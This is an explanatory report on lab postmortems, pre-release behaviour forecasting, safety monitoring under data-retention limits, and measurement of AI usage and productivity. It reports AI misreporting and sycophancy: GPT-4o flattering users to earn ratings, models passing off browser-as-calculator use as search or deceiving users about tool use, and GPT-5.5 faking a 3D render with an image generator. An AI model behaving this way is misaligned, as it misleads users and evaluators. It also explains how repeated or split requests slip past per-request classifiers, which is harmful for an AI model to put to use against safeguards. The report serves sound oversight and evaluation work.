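OpenAI's standard tests generally showed good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

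The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the test. Only the expert testers judged the answers by a different standard and noticed something wrong.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for several days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the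 time. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI then changed its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
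- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it could have reversed the decision in April, but it will be hard to apply. Testers will often feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, and a lab that stopped for every complaint would release very little. A sensible compromise is to delay the update long enough to build a test for their concern. The volunteers may help less, since people who sign up to try new models are probably not typical users.

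The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". Willison (2025) later compared the fuller account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

### Three faults in Claude, 2025

GPT-4o's sycophancy was widespread and easy to see, which helps explain why OpenAI caught it within days. Anthropic took weeks to find three faults that affected only some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, all three were in the systems that run the models.

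| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse | Fix on 4 September, in place on its own services by 16 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
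| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Claude sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The third fault had existed for months in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A workaround from December 2024 hid it until Anthropic removed the workaround, because the company thought it had fixed the underlying cause.

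The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August to spread work among servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. An error in a small share of requests can affect that many people. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected much more than others.

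Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline would also have been hard to see because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose the wrong server cut a model's success rate from 80% to 60%. If 0.8% of requests went there, the average would fall by only 0.16 points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point. Even if 16% of requests went there, the average would fall by only about three points.

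Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

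Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. Those tools may help as much as the new tests, because the complaints contained evidence of the routing error for weeks. If engineers could have sorted the complaints by the type of server that produced each answer, they would probably have noticed the error.

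### Replaying real conversations

Another way to find failures is to make the tests before launch more like real use. OpenAI was building tests from past ChatGPT conversations by December 2025, under the name "production evaluations". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a successor in June, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

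1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Use an automated audit to search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and treat the result as a forecast.
5. After the launch, make the same count on real conversations and compare.

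The last step lets a lab check whether its forecast was right, which it can't do with most safety tests. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

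The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, built from conversations that had previously made models misbehave, were right for seven of the 13.

Replaying conversations did less well against the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying gave the better estimate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average accuracy was no better. It was better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed a lot, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed little. This is still useful because a lab mainly needs warning of large changes, but before a launch the lab can't tell which forecasts reflect real large changes and which are errors.

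The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI's audit would have discovered the behaviour before GPT-5.1 came out if the method had existed then. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

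The method has some limits that better engineering won't remove. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including that failure. Old conversations also leave out requests that people will make only after they learn what the new model can do. Because the new model writes only one answer in each conversation, the method can't show how a model and a user might influence each other over an hour.

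Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 of its own staff's coding sessions. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and examples of past tool responses, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on past programming tasks was a similar kind of replay.

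Outside researchers seldom have access to a lab's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public chats as a substitute. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers could therefore use public chats to check a lab's figures roughly, but not precisely.

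Replay might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which appeared in ordinary conversations, but only if the audit had treated flattery as misbehaviour. Replay would be less helpful for business use. The main study left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, and from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

### Monitoring against privacy

Many businesses have zero data retention contracts, which require the lab to delete their prompts and answers once it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but they have no earlier requests to compare it with.

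Checking each request separately helps attackers who are willing to try repeatedly. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts to get a harmful answer, and an attacker sends 300 slightly different versions of the same request. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who saw all 300 together would easily recognise the attack. Large campaigns are also hard to detect one request at a time, because an attacker can split the work into steps that each look harmless.

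Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The rule covers Mythos-class models on every platform, including other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, one of a small number of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company promised not to train new models on the data. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

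Business customers objected quickly. GitHub (2026) warned users of its coding assistant that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models it offered, required data retention. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of this requirement, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cited The Verge.

The objections were partly legal and contractual. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies also face strict rules about who may see certain material. A promise that Anthropic's reviewers would rarely look at the data did not solve the problem for a law firm whose privileged documents no outsider may read.

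OpenAI offered an alternative first, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer gets the full alert. However, OpenAI has not promised zero retention for every future model, and its developer terms allow it to make particular models ineligible.

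Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. The customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them. When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they give the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team can then look up the conversations itself. The system entered public beta in November.

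Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the announcement as a retreat under pressure from customers. Anthropic did retreat on who holds the data, but The Stack pointed out that customers must still store it where Anthropic's systems can monitor it. Anthropic made a larger, temporary concession by letting eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready for them. For those customers, it accepted the gap in monitoring that the June rule was meant to close. Businesses with known identities are probably safer than anonymous users, but Anthropic says some misuse has involved stolen enterprise credentials.

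The new system should work well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief uses its credentials or an AI agent breaks into one of its databases. The customer wants to know, and its staff can judge whether the alert is real. The system is less suited to a company that is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers on the temporary arrangement, and Anthropic can withdraw it after misuse.

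Limiting access to conversations also makes the safeguards harder to improve. In June Anthropic said that stored conversations would help it identify and reduce false positives. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its staff can't read the conversations and it doesn't train classifiers on them, so it will depend more on customers to say when an alert was wrong.

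## Measuring what people use the models for

Labs search conversations for failures, and the same conversations also show what people use a model for. OpenAI and Anthropic publish statistics from millions of conversations, and few outsiders have comparable data.

### Usage, exposure and effect

Usage is what people ask a model to do. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, or that people already do with it. An effect is a change that would not have happened without the model.

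Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of 20 tasks. A model could do 12 of them, so the job's theoretical exposure is 60%. A lab finds requests in its logs that match five of the 20, so the observed exposure is 25%. One request is for a letter reminding a customer to pay. The log contains the letter, but it doesn't show whether the bookkeeper sent it, how much of it she rewrote first, or whether the customer paid sooner.

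Usage is also a poor guide to how much a task matters. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of 207,049 research sessions that Anthropic published in November 2026. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

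### How Clio works

Hiring people to read millions of conversations would be slow and invade users' privacy. Anthropic instead built Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), a system in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only the patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what a population searches for without revealing any individual's searches.

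Imagine that a woman in Leeds gives Claude her name and address and asks for help appealing a parking fine. Clio would handle her conversation in five steps:

1. **Extracting.** Claude notes features of the conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Here it might write "the user wants to appeal a parking fine".
2. **Grouping.** Software puts notes with similar meanings into clusters, so hers joins other notes about fines.
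3. **Describing.** Claude writes a title and summary for the cluster, perhaps "challenging fines and penalties".
4. **Dropping small groups.** Clio removes clusters that contain too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how someone might extract private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
5. **Checking.** A model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary with a name in it would score 1, and one with only general details would score 5.

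Clio can also arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, so that a researcher can start with legal questions and work down to parking fines.

To test Clio's accuracy, its developers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics and checked whether Clio could recover the topics. It was right 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to classify, because people change the subject or don't say exactly what they want.

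The fourth step protects users but hides rare uses. If 30 people used a model for the same unusual purpose, their cluster would not appear in the results, however dangerous the purpose was. Clio's published statistics are therefore a much better guide to common uses than to risky ones.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index in February 2025. For the index, Claude matches each conversation to the best-fitting task in O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks people perform in each occupation. Anthropic then assigns the conversation to the occupation in which people typically do that task.

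This method doesn't record the user's occupation. If a shop owner asks Claude to fix the code on her website, the index counts a programming task. Such cases are common. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* links work messages from US users to their reported occupations. Across eight occupational groups, between 11% and 30% of messages involved tasks from another occupation, not counting generic work.

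The index also divides conversations into automation and augmentation, based on how people work with Claude. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input. This covers directive requests, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user mostly reports back on a result or asks for an adjustment. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together, for example when the user develops a draft over several rounds, learns about a subject, or asks Claude to check the user's work.

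These labels describe only the conversation. Someone who asks for a translation may spend an hour correcting it afterwards, but the index would still count the conversation as automation. Automation in this sense also does not mean that anybody has lost a job.

The first edition found more augmentation (57%) than automation (43%) and assigned 37% of conversations to computing and mathematical occupations. Later in 2025, *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added business customers who access Claude through the API, and found that they used it to automate tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of task complexity, Claude's autonomy and whether Claude succeeded. Claude produced these measures by answering questions about the transcripts, so "success" means that Claude rated the conversation as successful.

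The newest edition came out in June 2026. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations continuously. This matters because usage varies with the time of year. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have made tax look like a major use of Claude.

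The June edition also classifies what Claude produces. In chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents or reports, and 11% guidance. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use accounted for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

Those shares count each conversation once, whatever its size. Among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Building an app therefore used at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation.

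How much people delegate also depends on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. If people move from chat to agents, the automation share could rise sharply even if they want the same work done. Comparing the 43% from February 2025 with a newer figure would therefore require separate figures for each product.

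### How people use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI and outside economists published in September 2025, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. No researcher read the messages. An AI tool removed personal details, and then GPT-5 mini classified each message. The classifier also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone.

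One classifier labeled messages by whether they were likely to be part of someone's job. Its instructions included "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of the increase came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT rather than from new users.

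Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled during that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share of all messages fell because other messages grew eightfold. Someone who saw only the percentages could mistake this for a decline in work use.

The study also divided messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and expressed a thought or feeling without asking for anything in 11%. At work, requests to produce something were the most common, at 56%. Writing made up about 40% of work messages, and two-thirds of all writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied.

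OpenAI now updates these statistics in a data series called Signals. Version 1.0 used 100,000 messages a month, and version 3.0, released in October 2026, uses a million. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports large changes over 27 months.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
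| Technical help, such as programming and mathematics | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These figures don't form a continuous series with those in the 2025 paper, because the two sources differ even for the same month. For July 2024, the paper puts writing at 36% and technical help at 12%, while Signals has 34.1% and 13.5%. The rise in work-related messages from 27% in June 2025, in the paper, to 32.2% in September 2026, in Signals, may therefore not reflect a recovery. Small differences between the sources may come from their rules about whom to include. Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, whereas the paper left out only people who said they were younger.

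OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), part of the October release, sorts messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 work activities. In the United States, making decisions was the largest group, at 21.6% of work requests. The share of requests about giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*.

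### Why the two companies' pictures differ

In 2025, people appeared to use Claude for programming much more than they used ChatGPT for it. Chatterji and colleagues compared programming's share of work-related Claude conversations (33%) with its share of ChatGPT messages (4.2%).

Part of that gap arises because the Claude figure is a share of only those conversations that might involve a work task, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of all use, including recipes and homework. Technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, fell from 18% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. As a share of work use, programming was therefore about two or three times as common on Claude, or somewhat more, rather than eight times.

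The rest probably comes from who uses each product and which products the companies count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out the programming tool Codex and says that it probably underrepresents technical uses. This omission matters more as people move to Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI. When a programmer switches from ChatGPT to Codex, the Signals data show less technical help, even if she is asking for more of it than before.

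Codex can't explain the whole difference, though. Anthropic's figure of about a sixth for code and technical work also excludes its programming tool, Claude Code, but is still more than three times ChatGPT's 4.6% for technical help. The categories don't match exactly, but Claude's customers seem more technical.

The companies also define personal use differently. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework. OpenAI's classifier sorts messages only into work and non-work, so a student's essay would normally count as non-work. The 67.8% of ChatGPT messages classified as non-work therefore include a lot of studying that Anthropic would not call personal.

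### Correcting for classifier error

In a sample of a million messages, chance hardly affects the measured share of a large category. If the true share is 5%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.04 percentage points of it. Classification errors can be far larger, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce them.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations, or 5%, are about law. A classifier correctly labels 90% of those, which is 450, but it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,500 as law, which is 475. The total is 925 conversations, or 9.25%, nearly twice the true share.

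If researchers know both error rates, they can recover the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 4.25 ÷ 85 = 5%.

The same errors also make changes look smaller than they are. If the true share of legal conversations doubled to 10%, the share reported by the classifier would rise by less than half, to 13.5%.

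The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates, which researchers have to estimate by comparing the classifier's answers with people's. Chatterji and colleagues did this with public conversations from WildChat. They used only 149, according to Thoughtful Technologist's newsletter article *How People Use ChatGPT*. With so few conversations, if the measured false-positive rate were 5%, the true rate could plausibly be 2% or 8%. In the legal example, the corrected share would then be between 1.5% and 8.2%.

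People don't always agree on the right answer either. The newsletter gives agreement scores of 0.46 for conversation topics and 0.13 for whether the user was satisfied, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low score for satisfaction is a good reason to distrust the study's finding that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not show whether an answer was correct or useful, as OpenAI learned when users approved of GPT-4o's flattery.

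These problems don't cast doubt on the main trends. The fall in writing's share from 34.1% to 21.4% is too large to attribute to a classifier that works the same way throughout, and errors like those in the legal example would make the fall look smaller than it was. Differences of a point or two between small categories are much less reliable.

### What the logs leave out

Each company sees only how people use its own products. If a lawyer drafts contracts in Claude and asks ChatGPT about her holiday, neither company's data shows that she uses AI for both work and personal matters.

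The ChatGPT study also excluded business and education plans, users who had opted out of model training, people using ChatGPT without an account, deleted conversations, and banned accounts. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they could distort the results. Excluding business plans lowers the measured share of work use, excluding minors lowers the measured share of schoolwork, and excluding banned accounts makes the study a poor source on misuse.

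OpenAI counted more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025, but it acknowledged that someone with two email addresses could be counted twice. So could someone without an account who used two devices or cleared the browser's cookies. The actual number of people was therefore somewhat lower, though nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much.

Shares of messages also differ from shares of people, because someone who sends 100 messages a day counts 100 times as much in the message totals as someone who sends one. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* reports that health was the main subject of 10.2% of the ChatGPT conversations in its data, but that 49% of people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject.

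Outsiders can check some of the companies' work, including the arithmetic. Anthropic has released data behind its index, and OpenAI publishes most of its classifiers' instructions along with the Signals figures, though it adds random noise to those figures to protect privacy. Neither company can publish the conversations themselves, so outsiders can't check the labels against a sample of messages.

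The Rutgers project gets around this by asking users for their chats. Its researchers analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 73,852 volunteers across the US. People willing to share their chats may not be typical users, and they may leave out sensitive conversations, but OpenAI did not choose the sample or the categories.

The Rutgers results also depend heavily on definitions. Health accounts for 10.2% of conversations when a model picks one main subject for each, but 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for whether it concerns health, including emotional support. Even at its mid-morning peak, work accounts for only about one conversation in nine, far below OpenAI's 32.2%. The most likely reason is that Rutgers counts conversations whose subject is work, while OpenAI counts any message that seems to be part of someone's job. If a nurse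 asked about a drug dose during her shift, Rutgers would count it as health and OpenAI would count it as work.

### Surveys of workers and firms

Surveys can cover people who never use AI, and so don't appear in the logs, as well as every product a person uses. One US survey cited by Chatterji and colleagues found that 28% of adults used ChatGPT in late 2024, more than any other chatbot. OpenAI could not have calculated that figure from ChatGPT's logs alone, because it doesn't know how many people its accounts represent.

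Logs are a better source than surveys on what people ask models for, because logs record each request, while survey respondents forget what they did or prefer not to admit it. Surveys are better for estimating how many people use the models at all.

Surveys and usage logs have given different impressions of who uses AI. Surveys in the United States and Denmark found more use among men, younger people and the highly educated. In ChatGPT's logs, users with typically masculine first names made up about 80% of active users in the first few months but 48% by June 2025. Both can be right if the gender gap closed after the surveys. It has not closed everywhere, since women made up only 12% of the Claude users in a survey that Anthropic linked to its logs in 2026.

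Surveys of firms tend to find less AI use than surveys of people. In August 2025, 9.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Two months earlier, people around the world were sending 716 million work messages a day from individual ChatGPT accounts. A manager may not know that employees use ChatGPT, or may not count polishing emails as using AI to produce anything. The Census figure also weights every firm equally, so a bakery that doesn't use AI counts as much as a bank that does.

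Anthropic combined the two methods. It surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and compared their answers with the tasks it had seen people do with Claude. Workers' estimates were generally higher than those based on the logs. Anthropic points out that not everyone does every task in an occupation, and that the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than average. Use of other companies' models, which Anthropic cannot see, may also help explain the gap.

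About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so many managers were probably using Claude for other work. A government that used the logs to estimate how many managers rely on AI would miss most of them.

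## Measuring effects on productivity and jobs

To measure how AI affects productivity and jobs, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. A log of a bookkeeper's requests to an AI model doesn't show whether she finished her work sooner, or whether her employer now needs fewer bookkeepers. Studies of these effects range from tests of single tasks to estimates for whole economies. The closer a study comes to measuring jobs and incomes, the harder it is to tell how much of a change AI caused.

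### Tests on professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can produce work that employers pay for. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

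Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of those comparisons. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). That leaves little room for improvement, and OpenAI omitted GDPval from its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September. The grading is also imprecise, because two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the results to estimate how much time an expert could save by trying the model first and doing the task herself if its work wasn't good enough. Suppose a task takes her seven hours and checking the model's attempt takes one. If 47.6% of attempts are usable, she will spend an average of one hour plus 52.4% of seven hours, or 4.7 hours. If 84.9% are usable, the average falls to 2.1 hours.

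This assumes she can tell good work from bad and doesn't have to explain the job. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one prompt and leaves out tasks that require talking to colleagues or knowing how a particular office works. Models performed worse when the researchers gave them less context.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger projects that clients paid for. Its 240 finished projects came mostly from freelancers and include product animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

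When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best system passed on 2.5% of its projects (six of 240). That same autumn, Opus 4.1 nearly matched the experts on GDPval. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of design and multimedia, which are harder for models. The index also leaves out projects that involve working with a client and most programming without visual output, so a score of 40% on it doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of remote jobs.

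Scores on the index have risen quickly since then.

| Model | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
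| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Part of the early rise came from better testing. The first models had one hour per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI system that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. It is harder to attribute the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 to better testing, because both scores come from Anthropic's own launch table.

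The choice of grader can matter as much as the model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human graders on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human graders passed it on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. A judge that can't operate the 3D software will miss that. Anthropic doesn't name the graders in its table, but its 17.9% for Fable 5.1 is close to the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5, which suggests a similar standard.

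A high automation rate doesn't guarantee savings either. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every project had reached the cap, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each acceptable project would cost about $360, but somebody would also have to check all 240 projects to find the 99 acceptable ones.

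### Experiments on developers

An experiment can measure whether AI saves time by letting people use it for only some of their work. METR ran one in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. If the programmers had decided for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, which would have biased the comparison.

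Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The study measured the slowdown in a small group of programmers using early-2025 tools on code they already knew very well, so it is weak evidence about programmers today. Their mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is more widely relevant, because many claims about productivity rely on asking people how much time AI saves them.

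METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both results are compatible with no effect. For the returning group, the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

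In a made-up example, a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take five hours each without AI and four and a half with it, and two large tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. AI cuts her total time from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If she keeps the two large tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%.

The 50% might be too high, though. Without AI, she might never have spent 20 hours on either of the large tasks. In that case AI gave her two extra pieces of finished work, which may be valuable, but it didn't save her 36 hours. Some of METR's participants said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents.

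The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

METR is considering several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from leaving some out, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but the keenest AI users would then have even more reason to refuse to take part.

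Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only the time spent on a task. A company also needs to know whether faster programmers lead to more finished software.

### One company, and the software market

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

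Some of that increase might have happened anyway. To separate out AI's part, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 32 after adopting AI, while a colleague who doesn't adopt it goes from 20 to 24. The first developer's output rose by a factor of 1.6, but the colleague's rose by a factor of 1.2 without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.33.

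Using this method, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. About 12% came when the developer started using it, and the rest built up with use. The remaining increase reached everybody at about the same time in early 2026. Better models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

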